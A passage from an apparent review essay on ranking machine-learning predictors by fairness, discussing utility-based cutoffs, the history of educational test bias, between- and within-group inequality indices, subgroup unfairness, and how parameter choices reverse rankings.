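Allowing small violations leaves more room for hidden ones. If the groups meet m independent criteria to within a tolerance ε, they must fail another criterion whenever the arrow is longer than √m × ε. Smola and Smola show that adding the most informative criteria still shrinks the worst possible remaining difference. On COMPAS, the remainder was too small to measure after two criteria, but these were the two directions that best described the data, not standard fairness criteria.

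The theorem matters less for the criteria most often used in this kind of comparison. If two groups have the same base rate, false positive rate and false negative rate, their confusion tables have the same proportions, so they meet every criterion that depends only on those tables. The differences these criteria miss then involve other information, such as how the predictor treats older and younger members of each group. When base rates differ, the designer cannot meet all of these criteria.

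## The case that predictors can be ranked only for a specific application

An auditor can compute most of the scores described so far without knowing what the predictions are for. Some researchers think predictors should not be compared this way. In a chapter reviewing the fairness criteria, Kilbertus writes that there have been only "some first advances" in comparing unfair predictors with one another, and cites Speicher and colleagues as the example. Kilbertus also writes that each of the familiar group criteria looks desirable in at least one scenario, so a principled comparison of their value for fair decisions is "virtually impossible without context and a specific application".

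The remark about criteria also applies to predictors whenever each of two predictors meets a criterion the other fails. To rank model A against model B in the loan example, the bank has to decide whether equalized odds matters more than predictive parity, and if Kilbertus is right, nobody can decide that without considering a specific application.

Kilbertus illustrates the point with three examples from Reuben Binns. Equal treatment of groups is the obvious standard in an election, where everyone gets one vote, whatever their skill or effort. It is contested in hiring. An employer may take skill and effort into account, but people disagree about what to do when past discrimination has affected who has the skills. At an airport, people may want to share the burden of security checks equally out of solidarity, even if the data show that some groups pose a higher risk. Equal treatment then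 competes with preventing deaths.

### Why the use matters

The same kind of error harms different people in different settings. A bank that lends to a future defaulter loses its own money, but when it refuses a creditworthy applicant, the applicant bears much of the loss. In a bail case, a mistaken detention harms the defendant and a mistaken release may harm a stranger. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) contrasts diabetes screening with college admissions. In screening, the patient bears the burden of both an unnecessary blood test and a missed diagnosis, and a health service can in principle test everyone. A college has a limited number of places, and people disagree about what it should use them for.

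Recorded outcomes are also more trustworthy in some fields than in others. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider a missed loan payment fairly close to the event a bank wants to predict. An arrest is a less accurate measure of crime, and its accuracy depends on the type of crime. Among people who commit the same drug offences, US police are substantially more likely to arrest members of racial minorities than white people. For violent crime, the racial distribution of people arrested is in line with victims' reports. A gap in false positive rates is therefore more informative for a tool that predicts violent arrests than for one that predicts arrests of any kind.

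Another reason is that a confusion table leaves out how the decision affects people. An applicant rejected by one college may graduate from another. Suppose one applicant has a 90 percent chance of graduating if admitted and an 85 percent chance if rejected, while another has a 60 percent chance if admitted and a 30 percent chance if rejected. Rejection lowers the first applicant's chance by 5 percentage points and the second's by 30, although the first is more likely to graduate. Kilbertus also cites a model by Liu and colleagues in which enforcing common fairness criteria can harm people in the long run.

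Finally, rejecting both predictors may be an option. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, gives the example of software that screens job applicants. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent researchers test whether its product predicts job performance. One video analysis tool gave the same video a much higher score after someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background. If neither of two tools works, which one has the smaller gap between groups matters little, and the employer may do better to use neither. Narayanan similarly argues that even if COMPAS showed no racial disparity, people could object to jailing defendants for crimes they have not yet committed.

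### The precedent from educational testing

Researchers on educational tests faced this problem half a century ago. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces their work to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which made people ask whether college entrance and employment tests discriminated. T. Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased against a group if it consistently predicts lower results than the group's members go on to achieve. Robert Thorndike proposed in 1971 that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in each group. In the same year, Richard Darlington proved that the two criteria conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or success is unrelated to group. In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed what is now called equal opportunity, and Robert Linn described predictive parity without endorsing it.

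In March 1976, the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an entire issue to the subject. In the lead article, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick argued that models based on group parity could sanction the discrimination they were meant to correct. Petersen and Novick wanted to treat fair selection as a problem of maximizing expected utility. Anyone who valued reducing disadvantage would have to include that value in the utilities.

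Alan Gross and Wen-huey Su had published a model of this kind in 1975. Petersen (1976), in *An Expected Utility Model for “Optimal” Selection*, worked it out both for a fixed number of places and for an unlimited number. Raju, Steinhaus and colleagues, in *A Logistic Regression Model for Personnel Selection*, later described the method, which has four steps:

1. Sort the possible results into four outcomes: accepting someone who would succeed, accepting someone who would fail, and refusing either.
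2. Give each outcome a utility, which may differ between groups.
3. Estimate each applicant's probability of success from their test score.
4. Choose a cutoff for each group so that the total expected utility is as high as possible.

The cutoffs are easy to derive when places are unlimited. Let b be the gain from accepting rather than refusing someone who would succeed, and c the loss from accepting rather than refusing someone who would fail. Accepting an applicant whose probability of success is p gains pb and loses (1 − p)c on average, so the employer should accept if

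p > c/(b + c).

If b and c are equal, the cutoff is 50 percent. If the employer values a good hire from a disadvantaged group at three times the loss from a bad hire, the cutoff for that group is 25 percent. When places are limited, the employer fills them in order of expected gain.

The method makes the values explicit, as its supporters wanted, but provides no way to check whether they are right. Raju and colleagues point out that if two groups have the same utilities but different test scores, one group may have a much lower selection rate. They add that an employer can avoid this by defining the utilities differently for the two groups. An employer could therefore start from the selection rates it wants, work backwards to utilities that produce them, and call the result optimal.

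*The linear utility model for optimal selection* (Mellenbergh and van der Linden, 1981) introduced utilities that rise steadily with performance, so that an excellent student counts for more than one who barely passes. Raju and colleagues tested their version on the records of 84,808 US Air Force enlistees. They checked how well it predicted success in training, but not whether people could agree on the utilities.

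Research on definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped soon after the 1976 issue. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the competing definitions gave people little guidance on when to prefer one over another. Cole wrote in 2001 that about 30 years of research had produced no analysis that could unequivocally show whether a test was fair. Politicians had already settled one practical question. In 1981 the US employment service began ranking job applicants against others in their own ethnic group, and Congress banned the practice in 1991.

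This history supports the claim that criteria alone cannot determine which test is fairer. It gives less support for using utility models instead, since they did not produce agreement either.

### Ranking by consequences

Corbett-Davies and colleagues revive the utility approach for machine learning. They argue that designers should choose a decision rule based on its consequences, and that requiring the rule to meet a fairness criterion often makes those consequences worse, sometimes for the group the criterion was supposed to protect.

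Their main example is diabetes screening. Suppose a blood test costs a patient c in money and inconvenience, and early treatment is worth b to a patient who has the disease. A patient with risk r gains rb − c on average from being tested, so testing is worthwhile if r is above c/b. If treatment is worth 50 times the cost of the test, doctors should test everyone with a risk above 2 percent.

They then estimate the risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race for about 15,000 US adults, using a recommended cutoff of 1.5 percent.

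| | Asian Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Share with diabetes | 11% | 9% |
| Share screened at a cutoff of 1.5% | 81% | 69% |
| Share screened among those without diabetes (false positive rate) | 79% | 67% |
| Cutoff at which 75% would be screened | 2.2% | 1% |

The single cutoff violates demographic parity and gives the groups unequal false positive rates. Doctors could screen 75 percent of each group by using the two cutoffs in the last row, but this would harm people in both groups. A cutoff of 1.5 percent implies that treatment is worth about 67 times the cost of a test. Under the two cutoffs, an Asian American with a 2 percent risk would go without a test whose expected benefit is 1.33 times its cost, and a white American with a 1.2 percent risk would get a test whose expected benefit is 0.8 times its cost.

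Every patient faces the same standard, but the groups' rates differ because their risks are distributed differently. Economists call this the problem of *inframarginality*. Whether the standard is fair depends on how doctors treat people close to the cutoff, but screening and error rates also count people far from it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of group risk distributions, no rule that maximizes utility meets demographic parity or has equal false positive rates.

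Corbett-Davies and colleagues have a similar objection to leaving race or gender out of a model. Asian Americans have a higher rate of diabetes than white Americans of the same age and body mass index. If the model ignores race, a nominal risk cutoff of 1.5 percent works like a cutoff of about 3 percent for Asian patients and 1 percent for white patients. In Broward County, about 55 percent of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with 65 percent of men with that score. A court that took gender into account could detain fewer people without reducing public safety. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that such a rule might be illegal or reduce trust in the courts, so it would not always be the better choice.

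Calibration doesn't determine which predictor is better either. A model trained on inaccurate data about Asian patients' age and body mass index was still calibrated, but its estimates clustered around the average. It put 97 percent of Asian patients above the cutoff for testing, compared with 81 percent for the model trained on accurate data. The second model is better because it spares many patients an unnecessary test.

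The argument is most convincing in cases like this one, where the person tested gets the benefit and nobody competes for places. College admissions are harder, because some people care more about academic preparation and others more about diversity. Even so, Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that causal versions of several fairness criteria almost always lead to a policy that everyone who values both goals would reject for another. A college can therefore rule out some policies without agreement on how much each goal matters, but it still needs to weigh the goals to choose among the rest.

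A single cutoff isn't always best either. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in an earlier version of the paper, say that a bank could reasonably hold each group to its own standard if this led to a better distribution of wealth over time. Someone who thinks unequal error rates are wrong in themselves can also accept the calculations and still object to the policy with the highest total utility. Corbett-Davies and colleagues allow for this view, but reply that supporters of the popular criteria have often not explained the ethical reasons for those criteria.

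### The same two predictors in lending and screening

A small example shows how the use can reverse a ranking. For every 1,000 people, predictor 1 makes 60 false positives and 20 false negatives, while predictor 2 makes 20 false positives and 40 false negatives. If a false positive costs 1 and a false negative costs k, the totals are

predictor 1: 60 + 20k,

predictor 2: 20 + 40k.

The totals are equal when k is 2. Predictor 1 is better if a false negative is more than twice as harmful as a false positive, and predictor 2 is better if it is less than twice as harmful.

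Suppose a bank loses 5 when a borrower defaults and misses a profit of 1 when it refuses someone who would have repaid. In diabetes screening, patients with a positive prediction have the test, so a false positive leads to one unnecessary test. If treatment is worth 50 tests, a false negative is a loss equal to 49 tests, because the patient misses the benefit of treatment but avoids the test.

| Use | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative | Total for predictor 1 | Total for predictor 2 |
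|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 5 | 1 | 320 | 140 |
| Diabetes screening | 1 | 49 | 1,040 | 1,980 |

The bank should choose predictor 2 and the clinic predictor 1. The inequality index of Speicher and colleagues, with their definition of individual benefits and α = 2, is 0.036 for predictor 1 and 0.031 for predictor 2. Predictor 2 therefore ranks better in both settings unless someone changes the benefits. The benefits need changing for screening, because they are highest for a healthy patient who has an unnecessary test.

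The lending row includes only the bank's losses. If a false negative (a wrongful refusal) also costs the applicant 14, its total cost is 15, three times that of a default, and predictor 1 becomes the better choice. So ranking predictors for lending also requires specifying whose losses count.

### When errors cost one group more

The harm from an error can also depend on whom it affects. An applicant with savings and several other banks to choose from loses less from a refusal than someone with neither. Suppose the 1,000 people belong to two groups of 500, and the errors are distributed as follows.

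| | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False positives in group A | 30 | 10 |
| False positives in group B | 30 | 10 |
| False negatives in group A | 4 | 30 |
| False negatives in group B | 16 | 10 |

If every false positive has a weight of 1 and every false negative has a weight of 2, the predictors tie at a weighted total of 100, as before. If a false negative instead has a weight of 6 in group B and still has a weight of 2 in group A, the total is 164 for predictor 1 and 140 for predictor 2. Predictor 2 is then better, even though every false negative has at least twice the weight of a false positive. If the higher weight applies to group A instead, the total is 116 for predictor 1 and 220 for predictor 2, so predictor 1 is better.

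The 1970s models included separate utilities for each group, which are controversial because they can look like favoritism. The objection is weaker if the utilities depend on people's circumstances. A bank that believes refusals are worse for people without savings could assign a greater harm to refusing anyone without savings, whatever their group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues likewise note that the value of screening could vary between people, for example with age.

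### Methods for choosing a metric

Stating utilities is demanding, and several researchers have looked for an easier way to choose a metric for an application. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, propose the "Fairness Compass", a tool that turns the choice into a fixed procedure. They work for the insurer AXA and argue that recording the reasons for each choice can help a company justify its system to users. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) also offers a flowchart for choosing a metric.

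A user following a procedure of this kind might first ask whether the recorded outcomes are reliable, and choose demographic parity if they are not. If the outcomes are reliable and wrongful refusals are the main concern, the user might choose equal opportunity. In the loan example, equal opportunity ranks model A above model B, because model A's false negative rates are equal and model B's differ by 0.15. A user who is more concerned that an acceptance should mean the same thing in each group would choose predictive parity, which ranks model B higher.

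The procedure shows which answer led to which ranking, so people who disagree can see which answers they differ on. But one answer can make all the other criteria irrelevant. A predictor with a slightly smaller gap on the chosen criterion ranks higher even if its gaps on all the others are much larger.

FairnessLab, an audit tool by Corinna Hertweck and colleagues, keeps more of the detail. Its users state how much each outcome is worth to the decision-maker and to the people affected, which groups to compare, and what pattern of distribution they consider just. This approach resembles the 1970s models but adds an explicit rule for distribution.

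The philosopher Stefan Buijsman uses Rawls's theory of justice to recommend focusing on the most vulnerable group and the fairness measure that affects it most. If blue applicants are the most vulnerable and wrongful refusals hurt them most, we could compare how often each model wrongly refuses them. Models A and B tie by this standard because each refuses 8 creditworthy blue applicants.

A method that goes directly from an application to a metric may also overlook which kind of equality matters in that application. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* compares three fairness measures with three egalitarian ideals. Some of the measures sometimes match some of the ideals, but none always matches any of them, and the correct ideal varies with the context. Users therefore have to decide which kind of equality matters in their case and check that the measure matches it. Narayanan would trust the measures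 even less, describing them as "at best diagnostics", which can indicate that a decision-making system discriminates but should never serve as constraints.

### Values without an exchange rate

The utility approach assumes that a person who knows the application well enough can say how many errors of one kind are as bad as one error of another. Some philosophers doubt that values can always be compared this way. They call two options *incommensurable* when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

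Joseph Raz's test for whether two options are equal is to improve one of them slightly. Suppose a judge cannot rank predictors 1 and 2 for bail decisions, where one makes more wrongful detentions and the other more wrongful releases. If the two were equal, removing a single error from predictor 1 would make it better than predictor 2. If the judge still cannot rank them after that change, the predictors were not equal, and no value of k describes the judge's view.

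If fairness values are incommensurable, fixing the application doesn't guarantee a ranking of predictors. Plausible examples of incommensurable values are a defendant's freedom and a possible victim's safety, or equal treatment of groups and overall welfare. This argument goes further than Kilbertus, who says only that a comparison needs a context.

A utility theorist can reply that the judge may be unsure of the exchange rate. Someone who thinks that k is between 1 and 4 would also find the choice hard after a small improvement, even if k has a correct value, so the test can't easily distinguish uncertainty from incommensurability. The court also has to use one predictor, the other, or neither, and any choice trades some errors for others. But a court can have good grounds for its choice, such as a vote or a fair procedure, without believing that it picked the better predictor.

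### Comparisons before a use is known

Many people need to compare predictors before anyone has decided how to use them. A company that sells risk scores does not know how every customer weighs different errors, and researchers who publish a benchmark want one set of results that others can reuse. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that the designer of an educational test likewise may not know who will take it or how many places a college will have. Cleary, who worked for a testing company, treated bias as a property of the test, while Thorndike, Linn and Cole treated fairness as a property of how people use it.

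Regulators have a related problem, because they must write rules that cover many systems. A bill proposed in Idaho in 2019 would have required every pretrial risk tool to have equal error rates across groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider such rules misguided, but concede that formal criteria are easy to apply across contexts with little specialist knowledge. They say their own approach is hard to carry out and "does not easily scale".

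General-purpose models are the hardest to rank. The same language model may sort job applications for one company and patients' messages for another, and its false positives are undefined until someone specifies a task and a correct answer. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* acknowledges that generative AI still needs its own method for choosing metrics.

Some comparisons are possible without a specific use. If one predictor makes fewer errors of both kinds in every group, it has the lower weighted error total whatever positive weights people assign to the errors. A supplier can also publish the break-even point for each pair of predictors, which is k = 2 in the example above. This doesn't rank the predictors, but it leaves each customer with only one value judgment to make, which is whether their own k is above or below that point.

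But the break-even point depends on the population. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in the example have a positive outcome. Predictor 1 then has a false negative rate of 20 percent and a false positive rate of 6.7 percent, while predictor 2 has rates of 40 and 2.2 percent. If a customer uses them where only 20 people in 1,000 have a positive outcome and the error rates stay the same, predictor 1 makes about 44 more false positives than predictor 2 and only 4 fewer false negatives. The break-even point rises from 2 to about 11. A customer who considers a false negative five times as bad as a false positive should choose predictor 1 in the original population and predictor 2 in the new one. Suppliers and benchmarks should therefore publish error rates for each group, so that customers can calculate the totals for their own population.

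## Whether differences within a group should count

The inequality index is the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. The two parts can rank predictors in opposite orders, as they do in the ten-person example of Speicher and colleagues.

| | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0.2 |
| C2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Under C2, the average benefit is 1 in every group, so the between-group part is zero. C2 is therefore fairer than C1 by group averages but less fair overall.

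The averages are equal because C2's errors cancel out. In each group, C2 wrongly refuses one person, who gets a benefit of 0, and wrongly accepts another, who gets 2. Their average benefit is 1, the same as for two people with correct predictions. But the undeserved acceptance does not help the person who was wrongly refused.

The disagreement also depends on the benefit function. C1 accepts 50 percent of each group, while C2 accepts 50 percent of the red group, 25 percent of the green and 75 percent of the blue. With demographic parity benefits, the between-group part is 0 for C1 and 0.1 for C2, so C1 is fairer by group averages too.

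### How the two parts are related

Proposition 3.3 in Speicher and colleagues describes what happens when a designer looks only at group averages. Among the predictors that meet some accuracy requirement, let T be the one with the lowest total unfairness and G the one with the lowest between-group part. If several predictors tie for the lowest total, T is the one among them with the lowest between-group part. If T and G have different between-group parts, then G has a higher within-group part and a higher total than T.

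G must have less between-group unfairness than T. If G's total unfairness were no higher than T's, G would also minimize the total and would have been chosen over T in the tie-break. G's total must therefore be higher, so G must have more unfairness within groups. For example, if C1 and C2 are the only predictors available and the required accuracy is 40 percent, T is C1 and G is C2.

The result holds for any total made of two parts, so a designer who minimized only the within-group part could likewise raise the between-group part and the total. The proposition also compares G with the best possible predictor rather than the one already in use. In the loan example, replacing the current model with model B lowers both the between-group part (from 0.0028 to 0.0013) and the within-group part (from 0.220 to 0.171).

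By Proposition 3.4, the between-group part of inequality can only rise or stay the same when an auditor divides the groups more finely. For example, if the auditor first compares men with women and then splits each sex by race, the new between-group part equals the old one plus the inequality among the racial averages within each sex, which cannot be negative. If each person is a separate group, the between-group part equals the total inequality.

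The between-group share of the total can be anything from 0 to 100 percent (Proposition 3.5). It is 100 percent if everyone in one group gets a benefit of 1 and everyone else gets 0, and 0 percent if half of each group gets 1 and the other half gets 0.

### Subgroups hidden by group averages

Dividing groups more finely can reveal unfairness that broad groups conceal. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. A classifier accepts all the black men and white women and refuses all the black women and white men. It still meets demographic parity for race and for sex, because it accepts half of each race and half of each sex.

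With the demographic parity benefits and α = 2, the total unfairness of this classifier is 0.5. It is entirely within-group if the auditor divides people by race or sex alone, and entirely between-group if the auditor uses both. Someone who cares only about discrimination between groups still has a reason to look at the within-group part, because it may contain discrimination against a subgroup.

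Kearns and colleagues report similar violations when they apply standard machine learning methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in later experiments, common methods for reducing bias often satisfied fairness constraints on single attributes while substantially violating them for combinations of attributes.

An auditor cannot demand equal treatment for every conceivable subgroup because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the subgroup of people it misclassified. They instead fix a large class of subgroups in advance, defined by protected attributes such as race and sex. Ten yes-or-no attributes already give 1,024 combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that checking a classifier against such a class can be computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods often work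 in practice.

Their training algorithm alternates between searching for the subgroup with the largest violation and retraining the classifier to reduce the violations found so far. On data about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes, it approximately equalized false positive rates across a very large class of subgroups, and the classifier still made useful predictions.

Small subgroups also produce large gaps by chance. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, trained classifiers on Californian census records to predict who has public health insurance, then tested them in eight states. For an ordinary support vector machine, the ratio of the lowest group's true positive rate to the highest group's was 0.95 for the two sexes, 0.75 for five racial groups and 0.56 for the ten combinations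 of sex and race.

Much of the fall in these ratios may be noise from small groups, even though the ratios suggest that the combinations conceal severe unfairness. With ten groups, a statistical test for equal true positive rates rejected equality only 8 percent of the time, and chance alone would produce about 5 percent.

### The size of the between-group part

Speicher and colleagues also measured both parts on the Adult and COMPAS data. They grouped people by every combination of sex and race and averaged their results over ten random splits, each with 70 percent of the data for training and 30 percent for testing. As before, they varied the share of people each model refused.

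The between-group part was a small fraction of overall unfairness throughout. For logistic regression on the COMPAS data, overall unfairness peaked near 0.6, while the between-group part peaked at about 0.01. On the Adult data, the between-group part rose and fell more than once as the models refused more people, and it was close to its lowest where accuracy was highest. The COMPAS data did not show this link with accuracy.

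The researchers suspected that the between-group part was small because there were few groups. They tested this on the COMPAS data by combining sex, race and age in different ways, and the between-group share grew with the number of groups. For some groupings, the random forest had a much smaller between-group share than the other models, although its accuracy and total unfairness were similar.

Jin and colleagues also found that the between-group part was very small and grew with the number of groups. *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) reports a similar pattern in recommender systems. For every grouping of users tested, unfairness within groups was greater than unfairness between groups and almost as high as unfairness among all individuals.

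The between-group share can be small even when the difference between groups is large. At α = 2, this share equals the variance of the group averages divided by the variance of everyone's benefits. When each benefit is 0 or 1, any group with both accepted and refused members has a lot of internal variance. The bank's current model accepts orange applicants at twice the rate of blue ones, but with the demographic parity benefits this difference accounts for only 9 percent of the total (0.047 out of 0.542).

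Some of the growth in the share would also occur with random groups. If an auditor divides n people at random into k groups of any size, the expected between-group share at α = 2 is (k − 1)/(n − 1). A COMPAS test set has about 1,736 people, so 18 random groups would account for about 1 percent of total unfairness on average. An auditor who uses many groups should compare the result with this baseline before concluding that the groups matter.

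### What happens when a method targets one part

Proposition 3.3 leaves open whether real methods for reducing group gaps increase overall unfairness. To find out, Speicher and colleagues used a training method by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and others to reduce the difference in false negative rates between white and non-white COMPAS defendants. The method limits the association between defendants' race and the distance of misclassified defendants from the decision boundary. The researchers trained a series of logistic regression models, tightening the limit in steps of 5 percent from its unconstrained value to zero.

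As the between-group part fell, the within-group part for white defendants rose almost continuously. Total unfairness rose as the limit fell from 80 to 60 percent of its original value, and at some settings it was higher than for the unconstrained model.

One possible explanation is levelling down, in which a method narrows the gap by wrongly labelling more white defendants high risk (a false negative here). This would raise inequality among white defendants without helping anyone else. The experiment covers one method and one data set, so it shows that the problem can occur but not that it is common.

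In a broader test, with 100 runs on each data set, Dentcheva and Tian compared an ordinary support vector machine with several methods that impose fairness constraints and with their own method, which penalizes uneven risks of error across groups. Every constrained method raised the within-group part. On the insurance data, the increases were all below half a percent. On the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute, a method that enforced equalized odds raised it by about 8 percent.

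Their own method lowered the within-group part by 3 to 6 percent on the Adult data and by 10 to 11 percent on the insurance data. It also made true positive rates more equal across groups, so narrowing gaps between groups does not have to make outcomes less fair to individuals. The within-group part could have fallen because the method made fewer errors or because it shifted errors from wrongful refusals to wrongful acceptances, since either can lower the index.

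The opposite strategy, limiting total unfairness, does not reliably reduce unfairness between groups. When Jin and colleagues tightened their limit on the total, the between-group part rose on the Adult data and fell on the COMPAS data. The gap in false negative rates also widened between men and women in Adult and narrowed between black and white defendants in COMPAS. They conclude that controlling the index has no specific effect on equalized odds.

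A limit on the total also limits both parts, but it can be too loose to protect a group. Logistic regression scored 0.145 on the COMPAS data. A predictor could score slightly less than that while making no errors in one half of the population and wrongly refusing 44 percent of the other half. The between-group part would be 0.04, more than a quarter of the total, so an auditor who checked it separately would notice the problem.

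### Who changes places inside a group

A method for reducing bias can change which members of a group are refused even when it leaves the number of errors in the group unchanged. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking Individuals*, studied this with seven such methods on five data sets. They trained a neural network on each data set, ranked people by its scores, and compared this ranking with the one each method produced.

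Their measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that switch. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. All the methods that changed the data or the training altered the rankings within groups. The largest changes usually came from Learning Fair Representations, which is designed to remove information about group membership from the data. On the Adult data, its tau was 0.002 among women and 0.034 among men, so its rankings were almost unrelated to the original ones.

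The usual comparison of accuracy and group gaps can miss this. The table compares three of the methods on the Adult data, where 23.9 percent of people have the positive label. The last row gives the chance that a randomly chosen person with a positive label ranks above a randomly chosen person of the same sex with a negative label.

| | Original model | Learning Fair Representations | Reject Option Classification | Threshold Optimization |
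|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 24.7% | 0.5% | 39.3% | 16.7% |
| Gap in acceptance rates, in percentage points | 26 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 76.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Correctly ordered pairs (women, men) | 81%, 83% | 50%, 51% | 81%, 83% | 81%, 83% |

Learning Fair Representations and Threshold Optimization, which sets a separate cutoff for each group, have the same gap in acceptance rates. Learning Fair Representations is only about 3 percentage points less accurate, but it accepts 1 person in 200. An organization that needed to accept 24 percent would have to lower the cutoff and would then choose almost at random within each sex.

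Goethals and colleagues therefore argue against comparing methods by the labels they produce at a single cutoff, because organizations usually have a fairly fixed number of places. They recommend comparing how well each method ranks people within each group, then setting cutoffs to fit the number of places and the chosen fairness criterion.

Reordering people within a group can be justified, but separate cutoffs for each group are enough to correct some biases. Suppose men and women with the same education are equally able, but biased data lower every woman's score by 10 percent. A cutoff of 0.50 for men and 0.45 for women corrects the bias without reordering the women. Goethals and colleagues prove that group cutoffs are sufficient whenever the bias preserves the correct order within each group. Reordering can help if the bias also affects members of the same group differently, for example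 if employers underrate mothers more than other women. It may also be the only option where separate cutoffs are unlawful or the decision-maker does not know people's groups.

The inequality index does not depend on who receives each benefit. If a bank refused 8 different creditworthy blue applicants instead of the 8 whom model A refuses, both parts of the index would stay the same. A low within-group part therefore does not show that a method chose fairly among the members of a group.

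### Unfairness or prediction error

The main argument for ignoring the within-group part is that it does not measure discrimination. Discrimination law and public concern are mostly about groups. ProPublica's report on COMPAS caused a dispute because black and white defendants had different error rates, not because the tool misjudged some white defendants and not others. *Group fairness without demographics using social networks* (2023) calls the between-group part a natural basis for group fairness. Speicher and colleagues accept that a focus on groups may be justified for legal reasons or to redress particular prejudices.

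With the individual benefits, the within-group part also mostly measures prediction error. The total depends only on the error counts, and in these experiments nearly all of that total was within groups. A company could therefore improve its score by predicting better for the majority without changing how it treats a minority.

Giving a predictor more information can increase the within-group part of unfairness, so that part does not simply measure a lack of information. An example in the appendix to Speicher and colleagues shows this. In a version with slightly different numbers, a bank has 1,000 applicants from one group who look identical to it. Of these, 890 would repay, and the most accurate policy is to accept them all. The bank then learns a new fact that picks out 200 applicants, of whom 99 would repay. Refusing those 200 cuts the number of errors from 110 to 108 but raises unfairness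 from 0.040 to 0.060, because the bank now refuses 99 applicants who would have repaid.

This example also shows why someone might want to count differences within a group. All 1,000 applicants belong to one group, so a comparison between groups would show no difference, yet the new policy denies loans to 99 creditworthy people for a tiny gain in accuracy. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, conclude that neither group nor individual fairness is enough alone. Group criteria do not guarantee fair treatment of individuals. Treating similar individuals similarly can preserve social inequalities if the measure of similarity reflects past bias. The inequality index uses a different version of individual fairness, but it has the same problem when recorded labels are biased.

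The case for counting within-group differences is strongest when the harm is avoidable. Some creditworthy applicants have the same recorded features as future defaulters, so no predictor can separate them. But Learning Fair Representations discarded an ordering that the original model had, while Threshold Optimization kept it and achieved the same gap in acceptance rates. An auditor can look for avoidable harm by comparing a predictor's within-group part with that of other predictors trained on the same data.

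An auditor who reports the two parts separately can sometimes rank predictors without deciding how much each part matters. Model B, for example, has less unfairness than the bank's current model both between and within groups. Ranking C1 and C2 does require that decision. Adding the two parts gives them equal weight, but decomposability guarantees only that they sum to the total. If the within-group part has a weight of 1 and the between-group part has a weight of k, C1 scores 0.175 + 0.025k and C2 scores 0.3, so C2 is fairer when k is greater than 5.

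## How far the ranking depends on the numbers chosen

An auditor has to choose the benefit function's value for each kind of prediction and a value for α before computing the inequality index, even without splitting the index into parts. A small invented example shows how much these choices can matter.

Predictors P and N each classify the same ten people. P wrongly accepts three of them and makes no other errors. N's only error is refusing someone who deserved acceptance. A correct prediction has a benefit of 1, and a wrongful refusal has a benefit of 0.

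| Benefit of a wrongful acceptance | α | Score of P | Score of N | Less fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.062 | 0.056 | P |
| 2 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.105 | N |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.056 | N |

The first row uses the values from the experiments of Speicher and colleagues. The last row uses the benefit that Heidari and colleagues gave to defendants wrongly labeled low risk. Neither paper argues that its number is the correct one, and small changes reverse the first row's ranking. It reverses if the benefit of a wrongful acceptance falls below about 1.93 with α held at 2, or if α falls below about 1.8 with the benefit held at 2.

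The ranking depends on α because P and N are unequal at opposite ends. Three people have more than everyone else under P, while one person has less under N. A high α gives more weight to differences among large benefits, so it counts against P, and a low α counts against N. Choosing α therefore partly means deciding whether undeserved favors or undeserved refusals are more unfair.

Atkinson made a similar complaint about income statistics in *On the measurement of inequality* (1970). Conventional measures such as the Gini coefficient depend on welfare judgments that their users rarely state, and he wanted economists to state them.

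Software can make the judgment even harder to see. The open-source toolkit AIF360 lets users choose α but sets it to 2 by default. Amazon Web Services' *Generalized entropy (GE)*, a documentation page for its bias-detection tool SageMaker Clarify, fixes both α and the benefit of a false positive at 2. The page also gives the index a maximum of 0.5, which is wrong for these benefits, since refusing every defendant in the COMPAS data gives a score of about 0.61.

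### The constant in the benefit formula

The formula for the individual benefit adds 1 only to avoid negative values, and adding 2 would also avoid them. Wrongful refusals, correct predictions and wrongful acceptances would then be worth 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0, 1 and 2. This would change the predictors' scores, even though the difference in benefit between any two people would stay the same.

| α | P, benefits 0, 1, 2 | N, benefits 0, 1, 2 | P, benefits 1, 2, 3 | N, benefits 1, 2, 3 |
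|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.062 | 0.056 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.105 | 0.019 | 0.015 |

At α = 1, N is less fair with the original constant and P is less fair with the larger one.

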